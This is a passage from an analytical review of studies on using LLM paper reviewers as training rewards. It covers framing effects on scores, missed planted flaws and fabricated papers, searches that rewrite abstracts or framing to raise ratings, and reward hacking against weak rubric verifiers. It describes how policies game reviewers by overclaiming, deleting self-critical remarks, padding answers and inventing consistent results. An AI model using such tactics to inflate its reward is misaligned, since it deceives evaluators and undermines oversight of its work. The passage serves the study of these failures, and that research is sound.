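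- *QEDBENCH* (2026) examines LLMs that grade university-level proofs. The density of mathematical typesetting had a correlation of 0.17 with the scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 with those from Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the newest of the three, it was −0.04 and not statistically significant.
- *PRAIB* (2026) reports how often reviews engage substantively with equations or formal results. The rate was 75.8% for GPT-5, 68.6% for a Qwen model, 42.7% for human reviewers and 28.6% for DeepSeek.

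The first result is mildly reassuring, because if equations impressed these LLMs more than they impress people, the difference should go the other way. But LLMs could still reward formulas a little, but less than human reviewers do, and *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) associates equations and tables with higher ratings for novelty and contribution in conference reviews. Qin and colleagues studied overall ratings, so they could also have missed a separate effect on soundness.

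The correlations in *QEDBENCH* are weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores, and a dense proof may simply be more complete. They at least suggest that some older models are more easily influenced by notation. The figures in *PRAIB* could mean that an empty theorem helps a paper or that it doesn't. A reviewer that skips the mathematics can't catch an empty theorem but may not give it much credit either, while one that engages with the mathematics might expose the theorem or praise it.

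Eriksson's experiment used human readers. None of these studies repeats it with an LLM reviewer scoring the same paper with and without a meaningless equation. A harder test would add mathematics that is correct but unnecessary.

### Telling reviewers to ignore style

The simplest defense is to tell the reviewer not to reward presentation, as the strict prompt did. It ruled out credit for polished writing, confident framing or strong claims without technical support. Better rhetoric was supposed to affect mainly the presentation score unless the paper also offered stronger evidence. The prompt also told reviewers to start from "reject", raise the rating only for concrete evidence, and choose the lower of two ratings when in doubt.

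The stricter instructions made the reviewers much harsher. Across the rewrites that changed one feature, the average overall rating fell from 6.30 to 4.93, a drop of 1.36 points before rounding, and 95% of papers scored lower. But the instructions didn't consistently make reviewers less sensitive to rewriting. The gap in overall rating between emphasized and played-down evidence grew from 0.47 to 0.72 points. The gap between assertive and cautious novelty claims grew from 0.47 to 0.61, while the scope gap barely changed.

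Some of that growth is probably an artifact of the scale, which allowed only scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Under the standard prompt, Gemini gave an 8 to 104 of the 120 original papers, which left little room for improvement, and Opus's emphasized versions raised its average score by 0.23. Under the strict prompt, Gemini gave an 8 to only 49 of the originals, which left more room, and the same emphasized versions raised its average by 0.93.

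The demand for concrete evidence may have contributed too, because a paper can seem to meet it by displaying its evidence prominently. I suspect the deeper problem is that a reviewer can ignore framing only if it can tell which part of its opinion comes from framing. Under the strict prompt, emphasized evidence still made a difference of 0.23 points in the soundness ratings and only 0.05 in the presentation ratings, even though the prompt specified where to credit better rhetoric.

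Qin and colleagues tried ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 and also found that stricter instructions could bring its ratings closer to the human average without making it much better at telling papers apart. Before they added guidance to be selective, the model's ratings were 1.46 points above the human average. The guidance cut this gap to 0.20 but only raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.377 to 0.387. A still harsher prompt, which described past score patterns and told the model to lower its first rating by about a point, cut the gap to 0.05, but the correlation fell to 0.321.

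A uniform drop in scores makes no difference to training that only compares drafts, but it could stop weak papers from passing in a system with a fixed threshold. A strict prompt may also modestly help some reviewers. In Li and colleagues' data, the rank correlation with human ratings of the original papers rose from 0.53 to 0.62 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.50 to 0.57 for Sonnet 5, but hardly changed or fell slightly for the other three.

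Other instructions might work better than these prompts, but the results are a reason not to assume that a sentence about ignoring style has solved the problem.

### Combining and repeating the changes

Opus's combined rewrites, which pushed all six features at once, gained 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one, slightly less than its rewrites that only emphasized the evidence. GPT-5.5's combined rewrites gained almost nothing, 0.02 and 0.05. Li and colleagues produced the combined and single-feature rewrites in separate batches, so small differences between them don't mean much, but the gains from the other five features clearly didn't add to the gain from emphasizing the evidence.

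A second pass by Opus increased its gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. Showing the rewriter a review of its draft was no better on average than a second pass without one. The review named weaknesses to address, but many of them needed new experiments, which the rewriters weren't allowed to run.

These diminishing returns are weak evidence about the limits of gaming. Each rewriter produced one version per round, and that version counted regardless of its score. A system that wrote twenty versions and kept the highest-scoring one would optimize much harder against the reviewer.

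### A reviewer that disliked the rewrites

Unlike the other reviewers, Sonnet 5 usually scored rewritten papers below the originals, by an average of 0.22 points under the standard prompt and 0.20 under the strict one. With GPT-5.5's rewrites and the standard prompt, Sonnet 5's average score fell for all 12 kinds of change, including by 0.31 when the rewrite emphasized the evidence. Its soundness ratings also fell slightly on average.

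The reason isn't clear. Sonnet may give lower ratings to some feature of LLM-written prose, or it may have detected damage to the papers that other reviewers missed. On the features that mattered most, it still rated the same versions higher as the other reviewers did. With Opus's rewrites and the standard prompt, cautious novelty claims lowered its overall rating by 0.50 points and assertive ones by only 0.06.

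How much protection this offers depends on which drafts a system compares. If it revises a human-written draft and keeps only revisions that score higher, Sonnet's scores would rule out many of them. But training usually compares a policy's own drafts with each other, and those are all LLM-written. A general penalty for LLM-written prose would lower all their scores alike, so the assertive draft would still tend to outscore the cautious one.

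### Noise and starting scores

Most of these results use one review per paper and condition, which is reasonable for estimating averages but weak evidence about any single paper. If a reviewer's scores for the same paper vary by about a point between runs, the reviewer's average score over 120 papers varies by only about 0.09. When Li and colleagues repeated the reviews from GPT-5 mini, averaging three reviews instead of using one changed the estimated effects by 0.04 points on average and never by more than 0.10. They didn't run this check with the other reviewers.

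The single review of each original calls for more caution because every comparison with that original relies on it. If a reviewer happened to score the originals too high, all the rewrites it scored would look worse than they are. That is unlikely to explain Sonnet's lower scores for the rewrites, which appeared under both prompts with separate reviews of the originals. The gaps between opposite versions don't have this problem, because the original's score cancels out.

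Noise distorts comparisons between papers with low and high starting scores. Under the standard prompt, emphasizing evidence raised the overall rating by 1.05 points for papers that an LLM reviewer had first scored from 1 to 3, and lowered it by 0.19 for those first scored from 8 to 10. This difference partly reflects regression to the mean. A paper with an unluckily low first score will tend to score higher when rescored, even if its text is unchanged. A paper near the bottom of the scale also has little room to fall.

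The evidence therefore doesn't show that framing mainly helps weak papers. Sorting papers by human ratings avoids much of the problem, because chance variation in the LLM's first reading doesn't affect those ratings. With papers sorted this way, Li and colleagues found no consistent tendency for weak papers to respond more than strong ones. The preference for emphasized evidence and assertive novelty claims appeared at every quality level with enough papers to judge.

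## Whether LLM reviewers notice unsound or fabricated work

The rewriting experiments changed only a paper's wording. Other researchers have damaged the science while keeping the look of the paper, to see whether reviewers notice.

A reward has to pass both tests. Noticing damage isn't enough by itself, since a reviewer that lowered its rating after any edit at all would penalize every planted flaw along with every change of tone. For training, a flaw should cost more than favorable wording earns. Let $q$ be the probability that a reviewer notices a flaw, and $d$ the number of points it then takes off the soundness rating. If unnoticed flaws cost nothing, the average cost of a flaw is

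$$q \times d$$

In the six-feature rewriting experiment, emphasizing the evidence instead of playing it down raised the soundness score by 0.16 points under the standard prompt. For a flaw to lower the score by more than that on average, a reviewer that notices 70% of flaws has to deduct at least 0.23 points for each one it notices. A reviewer that notices 12% has to deduct at least 1.33 points, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 4. Most studies measure how often reviewers notice flaws, and few measure how the rating changes.

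### Breaking the link between evidence and claims

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, started with 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences. They had GPT-4o-mini map each paper's reasoning as a hierarchy, in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the paper's main findings. The model then broke one link and edited the paper to match, in one of three ways:

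- It changed a finding so that the conclusions no longer supported it, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- It added something to a conclusion that the experiments never showed. One paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also claimed a gain of 7%.
- It weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion that depended on it.

This produced 391 damaged versions. Another 540 versions had harmless edits, such as British spelling, minor grammar mistakes or a different layout. The harmless versions are needed because an LLM's review tends to change when the text changes, even if the science stays the same.

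Twelve reviewer set-ups then read the papers, some of them general models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and others specialized reviewing systems. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review with the review of the original paper by the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. They didn't collect a separate soundness rating, so the study gives only indirect evidence about a soundness reward.

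No set-up reacted significantly more to the damaged versions than to the harmless ones on any of the three measures. To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

$$z = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}_{\text{damaged}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change from the original review and $\sigma_{\text{harmless}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Averaged over the three measures, the most sensitive reviewer scored 0.126, so damage to the reasoning moved its reviews by about an eighth of their ordinary fluctuation. An artificial reviewer, which always added a comment about the flaw and lowered its score, reached 1.702. The method can therefore pick up a reaction when there is one.

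Small reactions could still have gone undetected, because the reviews changed a lot even after harmless edits. The old and new reviews of a paper shared only 27% to 57% of their assertions, depending on the reviewer. The damage from the other edits wasn't always clear either. Human annotators judged that about 90% of those edits made the paper less sound, but their agreement with one another on this question was low.

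Alternatively, two effects may have canceled out. Many of the damaged versions claim more than the originals did, and LLM reviewers tend to reward assertive claims, so a reviewer might have lowered the score for the missing support and raised it about as much for the bolder finding. The reviewer would then be better at noticing unsound work than its scores suggest, but the scores would be no better as a reward, since a policy would lose nothing by overclaiming.

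### A test of the soundness rating itself

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the six-feature experiment, did record soundness ratings in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*. They had GPT-4o remove or obscure technical details in 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers, then had the same model review the papers before and after these changes.

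The average soundness rating fell by less than 0.005 points. With whole-number ratings and one review per version, that is a net loss of at most two points across 508 papers. The overall rating fell by 0.07 on a 10-point scale. A paper can lose some detail and still support its claims, so it isn't clear how far the ratings should have dropped. But a reviewer that takes methods into account should have lowered more than a couple of them.

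Li, Li and colleagues emphasize a different result, a statistically significant fall in the presentation rating. They conclude that the model mistook missing methods for poor writing. If so, separate scores would have put the penalty for missing methods in the presentation rating, which a soundness reward ignores. But the penalty was very small, since the average fall in presentation also rounds to 0.00.

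### What newer models catch

Models newer than GPT-4o find far more planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. Three LLM judges decided whether each review had identified the error. The table gives the share of errors that three general models caught with two different prompts.

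| Reviewer | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. The detailed prompt had 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. The detailed prompt helped much more than the strict prompts in the rewriting experiments, perhaps because it gave reviewers a procedure, while most of the strict prompts' instructions were to be harsher. A designer who uses a casual prompt could get a far weaker reviewer than the model is capable of being.

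OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, did much worse. It caught 1.7% of the errors in machine learning papers, the field it was trained on. Its size may explain much of this, but learning to write like a human reviewer evidently didn't teach it to check a paper. Human reviewers also miss most planted errors, so their reviews may not be good training data for finding them.

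Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors closer to what a soundness rating covers. Their best reviewer was GPT-5.5 in a system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. On 24 papers from eight fields, it caught 85.2% of flaws in experimental design or analysis, 83.3% of false claims and 70.0% of reasoning errors, but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers. Overall it caught 71.6%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt.

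Some of these errors resemble the ones that Dycke and Gurevych planted, so Dycke and Gurevych's result may not describe today's best reviewers. The tasks also differed. Nguyen and colleagues asked for a list of problems and checked whether it included the planted one, while Dycke and Gurevych asked for an ordinary review and checked whether its overall tone and score changed. A model could list a flaw when asked for problems and still give it little weight in its verdict.

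Weaker models remain poor reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models on 145 errors in ICLR 2026 submissions. They caught 12.1%, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures. When given only the text, they gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 to every group of unaltered papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Developers who choose a cheap model because training needs many thousands of reviews could easily end up with a reviewer like this.

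### False alarms and missing ratings

A reviewer can catch many errors simply by making many comments. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, the most of any single system, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

Zubeldia and colleagues did check, by running the reviewers on unaltered papers. With the detailed prompt, 11.5% to 22.7% of the three general models' complaints about machine learning papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, LLM judges and computer checks found that 67% of these complaints were false for machine learning papers and 30% for astrophysics papers. If complaints like these lowered the soundness rating, a policy could raise its score by leaving out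 correct mathematics.

Combining reviewers catches more errors because they don't all miss the same ones. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100, and Nguyen and colleagues reached 83.3% by pooling six models. But pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms, so someone still has to decide which complaints should count against the paper.

These benchmarks measure $q$ but not $d$, since none reports how far the soundness rating fell when a reviewer found an error. The closest evidence is that GPT-5.5, in the passage-by-passage system, averaged 22 comments on papers with poor citation records, review scores or decisions, and 16 on papers that had done well. The comments therefore contain information about quality, but there is some reason to doubt that the model would turn it into an appropriate soundness rating.

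### Reviewers that flag a problem and accept the paper

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked at both review comments and scores. They built a system that writes papers from invented data without running any experiments. The papers faked rigor in five broad ways: overstated gains, selective comparisons, a show of statistical care, polished presentation and flawed proofs. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and a paper counted as accepted if its overall score passed a threshold based on real ICLR 2025 submissions. The writing system never saw the reviews, so it was not optimizing against the reviewers.

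Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report acceptance rates for fabricated papers of up to 18% in the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026. The abstract of the earlier preprint gives 82.0%, which secondary reports have repeated. The two abstracts are otherwise nearly identical, and the later one doesn't explain the change. The preprint's tables don't explain it either, because their acceptance rates for the different kinds of fabricated paper range from 32% to 82%. The two abstracts' figures add up to 100%, so someone may have swapped acceptances and rejections in one version, but that is only a guess.

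The later figure, 18%, is the better one to use, and it supports a much weaker conclusion. In the preprint, one of the two thresholds was set so that the reviewers would accept about 32% of real submissions. If the published version kept that threshold, the reviewers accepted fabricated papers less often than real ones, whereas a rate of 82% would have meant they accepted them far more often.

Both versions report that reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it an accepting score. In the preprint, o3 raised such concerns about 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the kind of fabrication, and accepted 26% to 52% of those it flagged. The other two models flagged no more than about 8% of papers, so their acceptance rates for flagged papers rest on few cases. These percentages all depend on the same scores as the superseded acceptance rates, so the pattern is more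 trustworthy than the exact numbers.

With a low $d$, the reviewer notices something but the score hardly reflects it, as happened here. There are more charitable explanations. A remark that the results look surprisingly clean is a suspicion, and a fair reviewer might not reject a paper over one. The overall score also reflects novelty and importance, which invented results can easily appear to have. A soundness rating might have fallen further, which would be an argument for rewarding soundness separately. Jiang and colleagues report only overall scores, so their study can't show whether it would have.

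They also asked reviewers to look explicitly for fabrication. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, this raised the share of papers with an integrity concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 44%. These rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

When o3 was asked only whether a paper was fabricated, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones, so its flags did little to distinguish the two. Tying the score to such a flag would make the reviewer act on its own concerns, but it would also penalize most real papers.

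### Whether ablations raise the rating

Adding thorough-looking ablations is among the most plausible ways to make a paper appear rigorous, but no study seems to have directly tested their effect on soundness ratings. Such a test would compare ratings of the same paper with ablations added, removed or replaced by uninformative ones. The claim that ablations raise the rating whether or not they show anything is inferred from fabricated papers. *BadScientist* combined invented ablations with other displays of statistical care and had no matching version of each paper without the ablations, so their separate effect is unknown.

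Other benchmarks test whether a model notices a missing ablation. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) includes a lack of ablations among its artificial flaws, and *AblationBench* (2025) uses ICLR submissions whose reviewers proposed ablations that the authors hadn't included. Naming the gap is useful, but a model can do so without lowering its rating.

Missing material may be especially hard to notice. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer mentioned that it was missing. If reviewers also overlook missing ablations, a policy may lose little reward by leaving them out. Including them might still raise its reward, because a reviewer that doesn't notice when a table is missing could be impressed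 by one that is there.

A direct test could use four versions of each paper:

- the original, with its informative ablations;
- one with the ablations deleted;
- one with the same number of ablations, but of parts that have no bearing on the paper's claims;
- one in which removing the supposedly crucial part makes no difference to the results, while the paper still calls that part crucial.

A reviewer who rated the evidence would score the original highest and the last version lowest, and would give irrelevant ablations no more credit than no ablations. A reviewer who rated appearances would score the three versions with tables about the same, and all of them above the version without. *Tampered ML* (2026) already pairs original experiment proposals with tampered ones, so building similar matched material looks feasible.

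### What no reader of the paper could know

The reviewers in these studies could in principle have avoided some of their failures, but not all. The text alone is enough to catch an abstract that contradicts a table, percentages that add up to more than 100, a causal claim based on a correlation, or a gap in a proof.

Checking a citation may require reading the cited paper as well as the manuscript. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system that has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, retrieval gave no clear advantage, apparently because the models' built-in knowledge already covered more of that field's literature.

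Invented results can be impossible to detect from the manuscript alone. If an honest team and a dishonest one submitted identical manuscripts, a reviewer who saw nothing else would have no basis for rating them differently. In *FabScore*, Zhao, Ng and colleagues (2026) define fabrication in AI-written research as a mismatch between the paper and its code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. A reviewer can't confirm either kind of mismatch from the manuscript, and the same is true of the mismatches in *ScientistTwo*'s papers.

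A careful reader can still be suspicious of an enormous gain or of results that look too tidy, but real discoveries can also look implausible. A reward that penalized suspicious-looking results would push a policy toward reporting unsurprising ones, whether measured or made up.

*BadScientist* mixes the two kinds of failure. A good enough reader could find the flawed proofs and some of the selective comparisons, but not necessarily the invented data, so even a perfect reader might have accepted some of the papers that got through. Better models should catch more of the visible flaws, but they won't solve the problem of invented results that are internally consistent, because the information they would need isn't in the paper.

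## What happens when scores are optimized

In most experiments so far, whoever rewrote or damaged a paper never saw the reviewer's scores. An author or a policy that sees them can try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Some researchers have studied this by searching for higher-scoring versions of finished papers, and others by training models on scores. The searches use real review forms with a soundness rating. The training experiments are closer to how a reward would be used, but the best of them score medical answers and research plans instead of papers.

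### Changing only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. (They are a different team from the two Li teams in earlier sections.) Their system wrote several rephrasings, had an LLM reviewer score the whole paper with each one, and carried the best into the next round. One version of the system had to preserve the abstract's meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third deliberately overstated the contribution.

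The main results cover 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash acted as reviewers. After each search, the researchers collected eight extra reviews of the paper with its old abstract and eight with its new one. These matter because the search can select an abstract for lucky scores as well as for quality. If a single review's score varies by about a point between runs, an average of six varies by about 0.4, and the best of 20 equally good abstracts would look nearly 0.8 points better than it is.

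A search succeeded if it raised the average overall rating by a statistically significant amount. When we take each paper's best result from the three kinds of rephrasing, the search succeeded for about 38% of papers. If the rephrased abstracts had no effect, three tries would produce a false success at most 15% of the time, so most of these successes are probably real. The successful papers gained 1.31 points out of 10 from Gemini and 0.88 from GPT.

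Those gains are averages over the successes only. With eight reviews on each side, a small gain is rarely significant, so it rarely counts as a success. The average gain over all 80 papers is therefore probably much lower.

In the successful cases, the soundness and contribution ratings rose more than the presentation rating, even though the research and nearly all of the text were unchanged. The new abstracts weren't more fluent than the originals. Those written from a summary were slightly less fluent, and the other two kinds showed no obvious change. Fluency was measured by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so an abstract could have become clearer in some way this didn't capture.

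The search chose abstracts by overall rating and used the criterion scores only to break ties, which could explain part of the pattern. Overall ratings tend to follow soundness and contribution more closely than presentation, so a search for a higher overall rating will tend to find abstracts that raise those two. This offers a designer little reassurance, because the soundness rating rose without anyone aiming at it. Given the same rephrasings, a search that selected on soundness would pick one with a soundness score at least as high. It is unknown how much of any extra gain would remain under new reviews.

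More searching seems to help. For one paper on which the search with Gemini had failed, Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about 17 times as much and gained roughly another point, after an initial gain of half a point. A single paper chosen because the search had failed can't show how often this works. Longer papers were harder to influence. Among 20 articles from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract is only about 1.5% of the text, the strongest kind of rephrasing succeeded on four with Gemini and one with GPT.

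### Changing everything but the evidence

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let an LLM rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also rephrase the descriptions of methods and results, but it could not change any experiment, figure, equation, proof or number. The system used the reviews of each draft to choose its next changes, and kept a new draft only if the reviews improved.

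Scores from three LLM reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across more than 500 recent preprints. The study counted a gain of at least one point as a success, and 75.1% of papers achieved it. The 1.21 average includes the failures, unlike the abstract study's figures. Some of the gain may be luck of the kind described above, since the system kept whichever draft had the best reviews.

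| Study | What could change | Search | Average gain in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The whole text | None, a single rewrite | 0.45, all papers |
| Yang and colleagues | Everything but the evidence | Up to 8 rounds | 1.21, all papers |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | The abstract | 5 rounds in most runs | 0.88 and 1.31, successes only |

Changing how the reviewer interpreted the paper worked better than polishing it. Rounds that repositioned the paper against related work produced a new best draft 49% of the time, and rounds that expanded the discussion did so 45% of the time. The rate was 28% for rounds with local polishing and 30% for rounds with table formatting, about the same as the 31% for all rounds. Rounds usually combined several changes, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one change.

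Self-critical remarks were deleted in 45% of first successful rounds. This would be expected with reviewers that penalize hedging, and it shows that a search can find that weakness without anyone pointing it out.

In one case, a reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. After the system described the same two datasets as complementary, the reviewer listed this as a strength and softened its criticism. All of the paper's criterion scores rose, and its overall rating went from 3 to 6. Explaining why the authors chose those datasets could help a reader, but it doesn't add any data, and a soundness rating is supposed to depend on how much evidence there is.

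However, scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, and attempts to explain away weaknesses made the criticism harsher in 32% of rounds. In terms of the effort model, the reviewers therefore put some weight on real rigor as well as on display. A policy that had used up the easy gains from framing might eventually raise its score more by running the missing experiment than by further reframing.

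An ordinary revision agent can get much of the benefit without being designed to game the reviewer. On a smaller set of papers reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the full system.

Even a single rewrite can raise scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues gave an LLM a paper and one AI review of it and asked for a rewrite. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. The rewrites contained more emphatic words, such as "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may". The added hedging seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging. Perhaps a few more hedges do little harm, or other changes, including new interpretations that the experiments didn't support, made up for them.

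The rewrites also made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more similar to one another by an automatic measure. A policy trained on the same reviewers might lose variety in the same way, and any weakness in those reviewers would then show up in nearly all of its papers.

### Training on a rubric

A search leaves the writing model as it was, while training changes what the model does on every later paper. The most detailed evidence on training comes from rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which each prompt has its own list of criteria. One criterion for a medical question might be that the answer names at least three symptoms. An LLM called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

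$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question without seeing the rubric. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A reward based on review scores is similar, but it has only a few criteria and uses the same ones for every paper.

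Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, once in each field with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also marked the answers but had no influence on training. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

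This design can distinguish two ways a reward can fail. If the verifier marks a criterion as met and the panel disagrees, the verifier is at fault. If the panel agrees that an answer meets the criteria but still thinks it is a bad answer, the rubric must have left something out.

### When the verifier is wrong

To measure verifier errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and asked how many of these the panel rejected:

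$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c\,r_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $E_t$ is the exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$, and $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the verifier credits at that checkpoint but didn't at the one before. Each criterion $c$ has a weight $w_c$, and $r_c$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the ones the panel unanimously rejects have a total weight of 8, the exploitation rate is 40%.

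With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged most of what the policy was newly getting credit for to be wrong. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The trend is better evidence of gaming than the level. A criterion becomes newly credited only when the verifier changes its verdict, and a verifier that makes occasional random mistakes will change some verdicts on borderline cases even if the policy learns nothing. Such mistakes could account for part of the strong verifier's 15% to 28%, but they can't easily explain a rise of 26 percentage points.

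Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The weak verifier's score kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, so the gaming was not visible in that score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found training scores that kept rising after a stronger judge's score had peaked. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. The strong verifier's policy ended at 0.316. Training on a badly gamed reward therefore still produced a net gain on an outside rubric, but training for longer reduced that gain.

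One possible warning sign can be measured without an outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer questions with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose and stopped narrowing at about the point where the scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

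The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the verifier gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.
- In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied, or a claim that lacked the required explanation.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistakes occurred in almost the same proportions. Each type has an equivalent in reviewing. For example, if a criterion asks for an ablation of every component and an explanation of what the results mean, a careless reviewer might give full credit for a results table with no explanation, or for ablations of some other part of the system.

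### When the rubric is incomplete

The panel also compared the strong verifier's medical policy with the base model it was trained from. The three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
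|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The same models judged with and without the rubric, so a more capable verifier wouldn't have closed this gap. The rubric rewarded the wrong mixture of qualities. However, when judging without it, the models were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it must have contributed to the size of the reversal.

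Mahmoud and colleagues then grouped the criteria by type. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, held 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

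A rubric can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every false or irrelevant thing that might appear in a bad one. A policy that adds more material to its answers will therefore meet more of the listed criteria and lose few points for its mistakes.

The mistakes seem to come mainly from the policy making more claims, rather than from any reward for false claims as such. When an answer to the same question met more presence criteria later in training, it tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01).

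These results don't prove that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on a rebalanced rubric, and they ran each configuration only once. A stronger verifier also made the decline considerably smaller with the same kind of rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

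### From medical facts to ablations

A soundness checklist of the kind described earlier could have the same imbalance. A paper earns points for error bars and ablations by including them, but it meets "draws no conclusion that the results don't support" by leaving such conclusions out, which takes much more work to check. A policy might then add ablations much as the medical model added facts, some of which were wrong or uninformative.

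The analogy is weaker for an ordinary soundness rating, which is one judgment of the whole paper. Its closest counterpart in the medical experiment is the judges' rating of factual correctness, which fell when the answers got worse. A reviewer might likewise lower a paper's soundness rating for including many careless ablations. But the policy was never trained to raise the factual-correctness rating. If it had been, it might have learned to write answers that looked more accurate to those judges.

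Ablations are also harder to add than medical facts. Adding a fact takes a sentence, while a real ablation takes computing time and can turn out badly for the paper. A policy that has to run its experiments can't add them as freely, and the ones it does run may be worth having. The comparison fits best when a policy can make up its results, or can run many experiments that take little compute and don't bear on its main claim.

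### Research plans that experts preferred

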